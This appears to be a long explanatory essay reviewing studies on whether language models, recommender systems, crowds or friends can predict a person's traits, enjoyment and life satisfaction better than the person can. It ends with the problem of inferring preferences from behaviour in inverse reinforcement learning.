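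Not every study finds that untrained models do well. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used a large sample of open-ended answers and found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customized the model to the task, with untrained language models performing worst. Customization has a drawback if the aim is to improve on self-reports, because training a model to agree with people's self-ratings also trains it to reproduce their mistakes.

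More importantly, the models' scores in Wright and colleagues predicted outcomes outside the questionnaire, namely people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had been diagnosed with or treated for a mental health condition. A diagnosis involves a clinician's judgment, so it is a better criterion than another self-rating. But to show that the models judge people's traits more accurately than people do themselves, the models' scores would have to predict such outcomes better than the self-ratings did. The University of Michigan lists whether they do as an open question, at least for major outcomes such as relationships, health and career success.

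### Simulated people

Other researchers have tried to predict a particular person's answers to almost any question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money, such as one in which they decided how much to share with someone else. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read a participant's interview and survey answers, except those it had to predict, and imitated that participant.

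Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again, so the model can be compared with people's own consistency, as the test above requires.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error on the Big Five (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Model given only demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
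| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The simulation covered about two-thirds of the distance in accuracy between guessing the same answer for everyone and using the person's own repeated answers. This is a fairer description than calling it 92% as accurate as the person, which comes from dividing 72.8 by 79.5. By that measure, giving everyone the most common answer would be 75% as accurate as the person, even though it requires knowing nothing about them.

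A model can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose a woman would say "yes" to a question on 80% of days and "no" on the rest. Her answers on two different days will match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. So the model in this study could have beaten the participants' own second answers if it had inferred their settled opinions accurately enough, but it did not beat them. Neither did a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which reached 75.2%.

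Park and colleagues also report correlations for survey questions with ordered answers, such as how much confidence someone has in the press, so the formula applies directly. Participants' answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later and at 0.64 with the model's. The model's answers therefore correlated with participants' settled attitudes at about 0.73, compared with 0.87 for a participant's single answer. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would inflate their consistency, but memory would have to account for much of that consistency to reverse the result.

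The results from the games are a reason to be cautious about what these models learn. Giving the model the interview and surveys made it much better at predicting what people said about themselves, but no better at predicting what they did with money. This was partly because the model predicted too often that people would choose whatever earned them the most.

The researchers estimate that the interviews also contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for working out another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The participant could have made the same inference, so the model's success here is better evidence that it used what the participant said than that it detected something the participant had missed.

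### New questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and put the questions from those studies to the twins as well. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

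For each outcome, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for a model given only demographic facts such as a person's age, income and politics. The twins' answers were also hardly any closer to people's actual answers than the demographic model's were. On a measure where a perfect match scores 1 and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748 and the demographic model 0.746.

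With a correlation of 0.20, the average twin would track people's opinions better than their own answers do only if more than 80% of the variation in those answers were random error. Answers to a single new question are noisier than a long personality questionnaire, but the consistency that Park and colleagues found suggests they aren't that noisy. The twins' low correlation may be partly because the 500 background questions don't contain much information about whether someone will share an article. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to the same question, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

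These results look much worse than the correlation of 0.86 that Park and colleagues report for the Big Five, but the two figures probably measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated its correlations across the questions each person answered, rather than across people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicts this for everybody will correlate well with nearly everybody's answers without being able to tell people apart. For example, the demographic model in the table above had a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five, although its average error was no lower than if it had given everyone the same scores.

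A correlation across people does not detect errors that are the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins' ratings are 3 and 5, the order is right but both ratings are one point too high. Such ratings are good enough for deciding which of the two needs help more, but not for deciding whether either needs it.

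### What friends see and people miss

None of these studies found a model that judged people's traits more accurately than the people themselves did, but most used a criterion that made this hard to find. The psychologist Simine Vazire used a different criterion in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). For each of 165 people, Vazire collected a self-rating and ratings from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took a series of tests of their behavior and performance, and Vazire compared all the ratings with the results.

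People were the best judges of their own neuroticism. Their friends were better judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. For traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, the people themselves, their friends and the strangers did about equally well.

Vazire had predicted this pattern from how easily other people can observe a trait and how much it matters to people's self-image. Anxiety is mostly internal, so the person who has it is better placed to judge it, whereas talkativeness is easy for anyone in the room to observe. Most of us would like to be clever, which makes it difficult to judge our own cleverness as calmly as our friends can, since they have less at stake.

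An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl used recordings of daily life as the criterion for accuracy. Participants carried a device that recorded short snatches of sound over four days, and the researchers counted how often each participant did things such as talk or laugh. On the whole, people who knew a participant well predicted this behaviour as accurately as the participant did, though each knew things that the other didn't.

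Outsiders can therefore be more accurate than a self-report, even without a computer. But their advantage is greatest for the traits where self-reports are most biased, which are also the traits where a model trained on self-reports learns from the least accurate data. If people who overrate their intelligence also Like chess and Stephen Hawking, the Facebook method will tend to overrate it too. A developer who wanted to correct people's views of their own intelligence would do better to train the model on test results or on their friends' opinions.

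Training on self-reports makes more sense for neuroticism because people are good judges of their own anxiety, but this also leaves the model less to correct. The model could still help by averaging out the effect of a bad day on someone's answers. To show that it did, a researcher would have to check whether it predicted a measure such as Vazire's behavioural tests or the diagnoses in the diary study better than the person's own rating did.

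## Can anyone else predict what a person will enjoy better than they can?

Ruth forecasts how much she will enjoy a film before she watches it, and her report afterwards may show that she was wrong. Someone else's forecast can therefore be more accurate than hers. That couldn't happen in most of the personality studies, because they judged accuracy by the person's own answers. Ruth's later report is an imperfect record of how she felt during the film, but she can't consult it when she makes her forecast.

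### One stranger's rating

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, height, home town and favourite book and food (Time, 2009). Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman made her prediction, then saw the information she had missed, went on the date and rated it.

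The women who forecast from a stranger's rating had an average error 49% smaller than those who forecast from a photograph and profile. But afterwards, 75% of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given a better forecast of the date they had just been on, and 84% thought so about a future date with someone else.

These percentages come from very few people. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports 33 women and eight men, but the paper's abstract gives a sample of 25. Both figures could be right if the 25 excludes the first woman to meet each man, who may have only supplied a rating for the others. That would leave about a dozen women in each group, so the true reduction in error could be much larger or smaller than 49%.

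In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that a peer would supposedly use to classify them as one of three personality types. Type C was unflattering, and its description included the claim that such people's partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. Half the students read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each label. The other half made their forecasts knowing only how one earlier student had felt on being labelled type C. Everyone then received the type C label. The second group's forecasts had 63% less error than the first group's. A separate set of 63 students heard about the experiment, and by a wide margin they expected the descriptions to be more useful than the earlier student's reaction.

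In both experiments, Gilbert and colleagues compared two kinds of information, not two people's forecasts. The stranger only reported how she had felt, and the participant used that report to make her own forecast. The stranger's rating had a considerable advantage because she had met the man. His height and favourite food reveal little about whether he is good company for five minutes.

The rating may also have helped by making the women less pessimistic about the dates in general. According to National Geographic, the women had a better time than they had expected. Any rating from someone who had been on one of these dates would help to correct that pessimism, and so help a woman decide whether to go on a speed date at all, even if it didn't help her choose between two men.

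The stranger's rating may also have affected how much the women enjoyed the speed dates, since every woman saw it before she met the man. If reading that someone else had enjoyed his company made a woman enjoy it more, her own rating would have moved towards the stranger's, and the stranger's would have looked like a better predictor than it was. Giving both groups the same information before the date doesn't remove this effect. A researcher could rule it out by checking whether the stranger's rating also predicted the enjoyment of women who had never seen it.

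### When borrowing works

Gilbert calls this method surrogation, because another person's experience replaces one's own imagination. The other person has lived through the event, so her report doesn't contain the mistakes people make when they imagine it. But she may have different tastes. In a passage that the blogger Deric Bownds (2009) quotes from the paper, Gilbert and his co-authors say that surrogation is more accurate than imagination when differences between people are small and errors of imagination are large, and less accurate when the opposite is true. They add that nobody knows which case is more typical of everyday life.

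A simple model makes the condition more exact. Suppose people's enjoyment of a film varies around the average with a standard deviation of *σ*. If Ruth takes the average rating of *n* people chosen at random as her forecast, her typical error (strictly, the root-mean-square error) will be

*error = σ × √(1 + 1/n)*

The 1 comes from the difference between Ruth's taste and the average taste, and the 1/*n* comes from the quirks of the people she asked. If *σ* is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the errors are:

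| Number of people whose ratings she averages | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 10.3 |
| Everyone | 10.0 |

If Ruth's own forecasts typically miss by 12 points, one stranger will do worse, but the average of ten strangers will do better. Even a huge crowd will typically miss by at least 10 points, because averaging removes other people's quirks but not hers. Her own forecast is still useful. If its errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the midpoint between her forecast and the ten strangers' average will typically miss by only about 8 points.

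Gilbert argues that people differ less than they think. Nearly everyone prefers warm to cold and friends to enemies, and people tend to live near and marry those who share their tastes. This is true, but Ruth already knows without a stranger's help that she would rather be warm. She is more likely to want help choosing between two decent films, where the difference in average enjoyment may be small compared with the differences in people's tastes.

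Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that when people predicted how much they would like something, learning how a stranger had felt about it was sometimes as useful as learning how a friend had felt. They also tested advice, in which friends predicted how much the person would like it. This advice was sometimes no better than knowing how someone else had felt.

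Gilbert told Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that when people use someone else's experience to predict their own, that experience should be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. A patient whose colonoscopy ended gently may remember it as less unpleasant than it was and mislead a friend who is about to have one. The experience should also be the same one the person is trying to predict. Gilbert suggested to Time that the only person who could really help you predict life with a particular spouse is someone who used to be married to them. He then objected that he behaves quite differently with his second wife than he did with his first, but suspected that this objection was an example of the bias he studies.

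People may also be able to improve their own forecasts without relying on other people's experience. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* says that attempts to improve people's imagination have generally failed. But Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe exercises that reduced errors in people's forecasts about living with an illness or disability by drawing attention to how people adapt.

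Outsiders have a clearer advantage when they predict what someone will do. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that people are too optimistic about when they will finish a task or how well they will do in an exam, and that observers predict these outcomes better because they give more weight to the person's past record than to their intentions. Outsiders can still be too optimistic, and the same paper reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. An observer who is good at predicting whether Ruth will finish her essay may not be able to predict whether she will enjoy writing it.

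### Crowds and people with similar tastes

Johannes Müller-Trede and three colleagues tested whether a group's average opinion could help people predict their own enjoyment. *Taste Test* (2018), a summary from Müller-Trede's business school, IESE, describes two laboratory studies. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, then watched and rated the full films a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgments accurately predicted a person's tastes.

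The film study comes closer to a fair contest than the speed-dating study, because the clips gave people a real sample of what they were forecasting. According to the model in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, which reports both studies, how much a crowd helps depends on how sharply the person discriminates between things they like and dislike, how similar the crowd's tastes are to theirs, and how diverse the crowd is.

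Ruth would like to consult people who share her tastes, but people who resemble her also tend to resemble one another. If ten of her friends all love subtitles and she can't stand them, averaging their ratings won't remove the error. A group whose members each differ from her in their own way is more useful, because their differences cancel out. Müller-Trede and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 opinions can be enough if the group strikes a good balance between similarity and diversity. The errors in the table above also stop falling by much at about that size.

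In *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, people chose music based on recommendations. The more sharply they discriminated between pieces, the more they tended to want the opinion of someone with similar taste rather than the majority's. Whether this is a good strategy depends on how reliably they can tell who shares their taste.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Sofia, who is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Five friends have seen both films and rated them from 1 to 5. Sofia and all five friends have also rated three other films, and one friend, Bob, gave those films exactly the same ratings as she did. Her choice depends on whose ratings she follows.

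| Strategy | Whose ratings Sofia averages | *Batman* | *Fantastic Four* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Bob | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Clique | Bob and Linda | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Whole crowd | All five friends | 3.2 | 2.6 |

If Bob really is Sofia's double, she should watch *Fantastic Four*, but three films are very little evidence that he is. If ratings followed a bell curve, two people with unrelated tastes would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 on three films more than a quarter of the time. With five friends to compare herself with, Sofia has a good chance of finding one who looks like her double only by coincidence.

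Analytis and colleagues ran simulations using 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes to find out when it helps to rely on people with similar tastes. They treated each person in turn as someone who had heard only some of the jokes, and used different strategies to choose among the rest. People who had heard few jokes did best by averaging everyone's ratings, even though tastes differed, because they couldn't tell who shared theirs. People who had heard many could do better by relying mainly on those with similar tastes.

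People varied widely in how much experience they needed before switching from the average rating to the ratings of people with similar tastes. Those with unusual tastes had the most to gain from finding similar people, because the average rating was a poor guide to what they would enjoy. For people with mainstream tastes who were about equally similar to everyone else, relying heavily on similarity never beat using the average rating, however many jokes they had heard.

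The simulations compare ways of using other people's ratings, so they don't show that any of these strategies beats a person's own forecast. They do help explain when a recommender system should work well. Many recommenders use the same strategies on a larger scale, by finding users whose past ratings match the person's. Such a system can search thousands of people for someone with Sofia's tastes, but if it has only three of her ratings, it has the same trouble she does in telling whose tastes match hers.

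### An algorithm that knows which jokes are funny

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. Those it beat included spouses, according to Valley News (2016). The researchers chose jokes because people should have many advantages in judging them. The experiment used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*.

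This compares the algorithm with other people, not with the person's own forecast. A wife who can't predict which jokes her husband will laugh at may know less about his sense of humour than he does. It is also hard to test his own forecasts with jokes, because he can't judge how funny a joke will be until he hears it, and by then he is no longer forecasting. An experimenter could give him only the topic or the first line, but that would put him at a disadvantage, as it did the women who saw only a profile.

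As with the speed dates, people were reluctant to rely on the method that worked better, in this case the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues found that this was partly because people thought they understood how a human chooses a joke for someone. Some of this reluctance may be sensible, because a user who can't see why a system recommends something has a harder time spotting when it is wrong about her tastes.

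Recommenders usually learn from ratings or clicks, but people can also describe their tastes in words. In 2026, Cruz and colleagues found that a language model that read users' past reviews matched recommenders trained on about a million interactions. People's own accounts of what they liked therefore seem to contain much of the information that a conventional recommender extracts from a very large number of ratings and choices. This result doesn't count against self-knowledge, since the model relied on what people had written about themselves. But reviews describe past experiences, and someone who can explain clearly why she disliked the last three war films may still expect to enjoy the fourth.

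### Predicting how satisfied people are with their lives

Language models can also predict answers to broader questions, such as how satisfied someone is with their life. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models information about 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their income, health, education and sense of freedom. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all small or mid-sized models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers compared the predictions with people's own ratings on a scale that runs up to 10.

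The models' predictions missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary statistical regression missed by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey. Guessing the average score for everyone would miss by about 1.7 or 1.8 points, by a rough calculation based on the spread of the answers. The best model did only a little better than that, and the worst may have done no better.

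All four models gave too little weight to how free people felt and to differences in income, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also greatly overestimated how much education raises life satisfaction. After the researchers accounted for personal circumstances, life satisfaction in other countries still ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, even though they had information about where each person lived.

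Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on similarities in language. To test this, they gave the models fictitious research linking invented experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, to higher or lower life satisfaction. They then asked about experiences whose wording fell in between. Three models' predictions changed gradually with the wording, while Claude's changed much less. This shows that the models can extrapolate from wording, but a sensible person with no other information might do the same, so the errors about real countries are stronger evidence of a problem.

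In September 2026, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared six newer models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, and found that the predictions varied too little from person to person. Among people with similar incomes, life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2.17 points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions varied 24% less than people's actual answers, and those of the other five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, varied 53% to 60% less.

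This compression is a serious fault if someone wants to use the models as a substitute for a survey, because very unhappy people will seem rarer than they are. It isn't necessarily a fault in a forecast about one person. A good forecaster who knows only part of what makes people satisfied should make cautious predictions that stay near the average. If the information in people's profiles accounts for a share *R²* of the variation in their life satisfaction, then for the best possible forecasts

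*spread of forecasts = √R² × spread of actual answers*

With an *R²* of 0.3, even predictions that used the profiles perfectly would understate the differences between people by 45%. So although Gemini's predictions varied the most, they weren't necessarily the most accurate. Checking that would require comparing each model's errors person by person.

The models did get some broad patterns right. All six predicted that people with higher incomes would be more satisfied, though they somewhat exaggerated the effect. They also correctly predicted that satisfaction would vary more among poorer people. In a follow-up experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, Powdthavee changed only the income in each profile. This strongly affected the satisfaction the model predicted but hardly changed how much its predictions varied, so the greater variation it predicted among poorer people seems to come from other details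 in the profiles.

A model can reproduce patterns across thousands of people and still be wrong about someone unusual. In the 2025 study, the errors were largest for the least satisfied people, those with scores of 4 or below. If someone is miserable despite good health and a comfortable income, a model given only those facts will predict that she is content, though she could correct it by saying how she feels. The average opinion of the crowd was similarly a poor guide for people with unusual taste in jokes.

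Both studies again used people's own reports as the criterion, and neither included a forecast. To test forecasts, a researcher would have to ask people how satisfied they expect to be in a year, have a model predict how satisfied each person will be, and survey them again a year later.

### The contest hardly anyone has run

Very few studies directly compare a model's forecast of how much a person will enjoy an experience with the person's own forecast. Müller-Trede and colleagues' film study comes close, since people made a forecast, watched the film and rated it, but the study compared their forecasts with predictions from a small crowd rather than a trained model.

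In a full test, Ruth and a model would each predict how much she would enjoy the same 50 films, and she would then watch all of them, including those she didn't want to see. Ordinary film ratings come mostly from people who chose to watch the film, so if Ruth avoids every musical because she expects to hate them, a recommender has no ratings from her that could show whether she is right. Analytis and colleagues used jokes for a similar reason. Several thousand people had rated all 100 jokes, whereas in the usual film and music datasets only a small fraction of people have rated even the most popular items.

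The researcher would also need to decide what Ruth may know. If she sees only a title while the model has thousands of other viewers' ratings, she will probably lose, but she might win if she could see those ratings too. The contest should also include a forecast that combines hers with the model's, because a model that is less accurate than Ruth could still improve her choices if its errors differ from hers.

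## Can a model separate what people want from the errors in what they choose?

To test a model against Ruth, developers need a record of how much she enjoyed each film, and they rarely have one. They do have an enormous record of what people clicked, bought and watched. So most software that learns about people learns to predict their choices, in the hope that this will also reveal what they want.

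A model may not be able to separate what people want from the errors in what they choose, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Inversion Problem*. They imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what you eat and orders food to match. Its manufacturer only wants to please you, so that you will buy another. The pantry keeps you stocked with milk and sometimes orders something new that you turn out to like. But you can't leave crisps alone when they are in front of you, which is why you used to keep only a few small bags at home. Because you finish every bag, the pantry orders more and larger ones until you are eating far more crisps than you want to. It predicts what you will eat very well, but you hoped it would learn what you want to eat.

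They call this an inversion problem because the pantry has to work backwards from what you do to what you want. A submarine crew has a similar problem with sonar. The instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, but the crew needs to know how fast sound travels in water to turn that time into a distance, and recording more echoes can't replace that knowledge. Similarly, more data about your eating will improve the pantry's predictions, but the pantry also needs some psychology to work out what you want.

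Developers can sometimes check the result of an inversion. Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but in practice umpires use something closer to an oval. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval, and an engineer could discover this by checking the rule book. Developers have no such standard for what Ruth wants. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but admit in the same note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

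Their main real-world example is an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The auditors found that Feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white American users, and white friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. Yet when the auditors asked, users seemed to value posts from both groups of friends equally.

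The proposed explanation is that people scroll through a feed almost automatically and act on biases they would reject if they thought about it. The survey alone is weak support for this, because people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they care less about friends of another race. Better evidence is that Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern, and that time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. So speed probably contributes to the bias. Deciding that the slower choices are the ones that should count is a further judgment, though most users would probably make it themselves in this case.

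### Longer sessions that are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) develops the pantry example into a mathematical model of an online platform. It assumes that the platform is run to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

Suppose Ruth opens an app that shows short videos. In the model, a reflective system decides whether she opens the app and recognizes when she has had enough. An impulsive system reacts only to the video in front of her. Each video she wants is worth *v* to her and takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each one, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but there is a probability *p* each time that impulse carries her into the next one before she considers stopping. The authors call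 *p* the "moreishness" of the videos. On average,

*videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*value to Ruth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

In each line, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers the ones she watches on impulse. If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Let *v* be 1.5, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9, so that Ruth wants ten videos. This is what happens as the platform makes them more moreish:

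| Moreishness, *p* | Videos watched | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops using the app) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, so each change looks like an improvement until Ruth suddenly quits. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that if the platform changes only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

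The platform could also have reached 15 videos by holding Ruth's interest for longer, so that she wanted 15 instead of 10. She would then have got a value of 7.5, and her session would have been just as long. Engagement can also differ from value for reasons other than impulse. For example, Ruth may keep watching a long series of instructional videos because it takes her an hour to find what she could have learned from a good five-minute video.

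A platform can make viewers worse off if it tries only to minimize unwanted viewing by making its videos as easy to leave as possible. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also makes each video better, so that *v* rises from 1.5 to 1.7. Ruth then watches one video more than she wanted, but her value rises from 5 to 6.

A user who understands all this may start choosing strategically, which makes her behaviour even harder to interpret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn into other music. Suppose calm music keeps her listening for 5 tracks and lively music for 20. If she always accepts the calm music, she has to refuse the lively music more than three times in four before an algorithm that maximizes listening will favour the calm. Her refusals are then partly meant to influence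 the algorithm, and someone who took them only as a sign of her tastes would underestimate how much she likes lively music.

Ruth loses value in this model partly because the authors treat her reflective preferences as her actual ones, though they acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. She may enjoy the last five videos and merely think she ought to be reading. If welfare is how she feels, those videos are worth something. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) adopts an account of self-control in which a person weighs reward, effort and alternatives in a single process whose result changes from moment to moment, with no contest between two systems. On that account, it is hard to say whose preferences the real ones would be, as it is in the dispute about whether each of us contains a rational agent.

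### One habit, four explanations

More observation can't settle this, for a reason that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out mathematically. They divide a person into a reward, which is a score for how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and lapses:

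*behaviour = planner(reward)*

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who tries to infer a person's reward from their behaviour. They make this as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward fits, because there is always a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

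Suppose Ruth eats crisps nine evenings in ten. Let *r* be how much more she wants to eat them than to go without. If she is noisily rational, with only random lapses, then

*chance of eating crisps = eʳ / (1 + eʳ)*

This gives 90% when *r* is 2.2. But other pairs of planner and reward also give 90%:

| Ruth's planner | How much she wants crisps, *r* | Chance of eating them |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: tends to do what she wants more | 2.2 | 90% |
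| Perverse: tends to do what she wants less | −2.2 | 90% |
| Indifferent: eats crisps nine evenings in ten whatever she wants | 0 | 90% |
| Tempted: rational, except that an open bag adds 3.2 to the pull of crisps | −1.0 | 90% |

The first three rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's three pairs, although their proof deals with definite actions rather than probabilities. The fourth row is the kind of explanation the pantry story relies on.

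A helpful pantry would stock crisps in the first case and throw them out in the second. In the third it wouldn't matter, and in the fourth it should at least hide the bag. Watching Ruth for another thousand evenings would make the 90% estimate more precise, but all four explanations would still fit. In the tempted case, the data determine only the sum of her wish (−1.0) and the temptation (3.2). The evidential reading has the same problem with *report = welfare + error*, because the observer knows only the report and can't work out both welfare and error from it.

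If an experimenter moved the crisps to a high shelf and Ruth then ate them only four evenings in ten, we would learn that seeing the bag affects her, but not whether the open bag tempts her into eating crisps she doesn't want or the high shelf keeps her from eating crisps she does want.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Nobody believes that Ruth is perverse, and scientists often reject far-fetched explanations because simpler ones fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

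1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can reproduce the behaviour by running one on the other. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can build the rational, perverse and indifferent pairs from it with a few extra lines. For example, the rational pair needs only a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
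3. A believable pair has to contain more than the behaviour. It must specify how strong each of Ruth's biases is and which of her choices each bias affects, so it is more complex.

Simplicity therefore favours the explanations that nobody would accept. Nor can we use it to distinguish what Ruth wants from the exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length.

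The first two steps require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation was a single character. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and that even one person's judgment varies between occasions. If behaviour alone showed which choices were irrational, a careful observer could resolve these disagreements by studying it more closely. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still not distinguish a reward from its opposite.

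They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these. They compare this to the philosopher David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. We all make such assumptions when we judge that a friend has made a mistake, and we often agree on these judgments, so people must share many of the same assumptions. One is that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the perverse Ruth.

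Looking inside Ruth's head would not by itself let us avoid these assumptions, because neurons aren't labelled with what they represent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but her calculations differ, so someone who could read them might be able to tell which she wants. That person would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

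Ruth's own words don't help either if we treat them as just more behaviour, because a perverse planner could also make her say the opposite of what she wants. They help once we assume that she generally knows what she wants and says so.

### Assuming particular biases

The obvious reply is that we know a good deal about human error and can build it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and then more gradually. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

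In one example, a person in a small town goes out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard method infers that the person prefers doughnuts and visits the café by chance. But the person takes a long detour to the café that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that allows for temptation can explain the detour and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

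Evans and his co-authors compared the model's conclusions with human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54% agreed with the model that the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hard to distinguish from an even split. Even a clear majority would show only that the model's assumptions match people's, and Evans and his co-authors call for a better standard than human guesses.

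The model also has to treat one set of the person's valuations as the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show why this is a substantive choice. Suppose joining a gym is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits afterwards are worth 30, and a person divides each value by 1 + *t*, where *t* is the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Without discounting, the plan would be worth 13 and she should obviously exercise, but she never values it at 13. Skalse and Abate point out that a person who changes her mind like this has no single "best" course of action. They also prove that, for people who discount this way, behaviour generally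 doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy.

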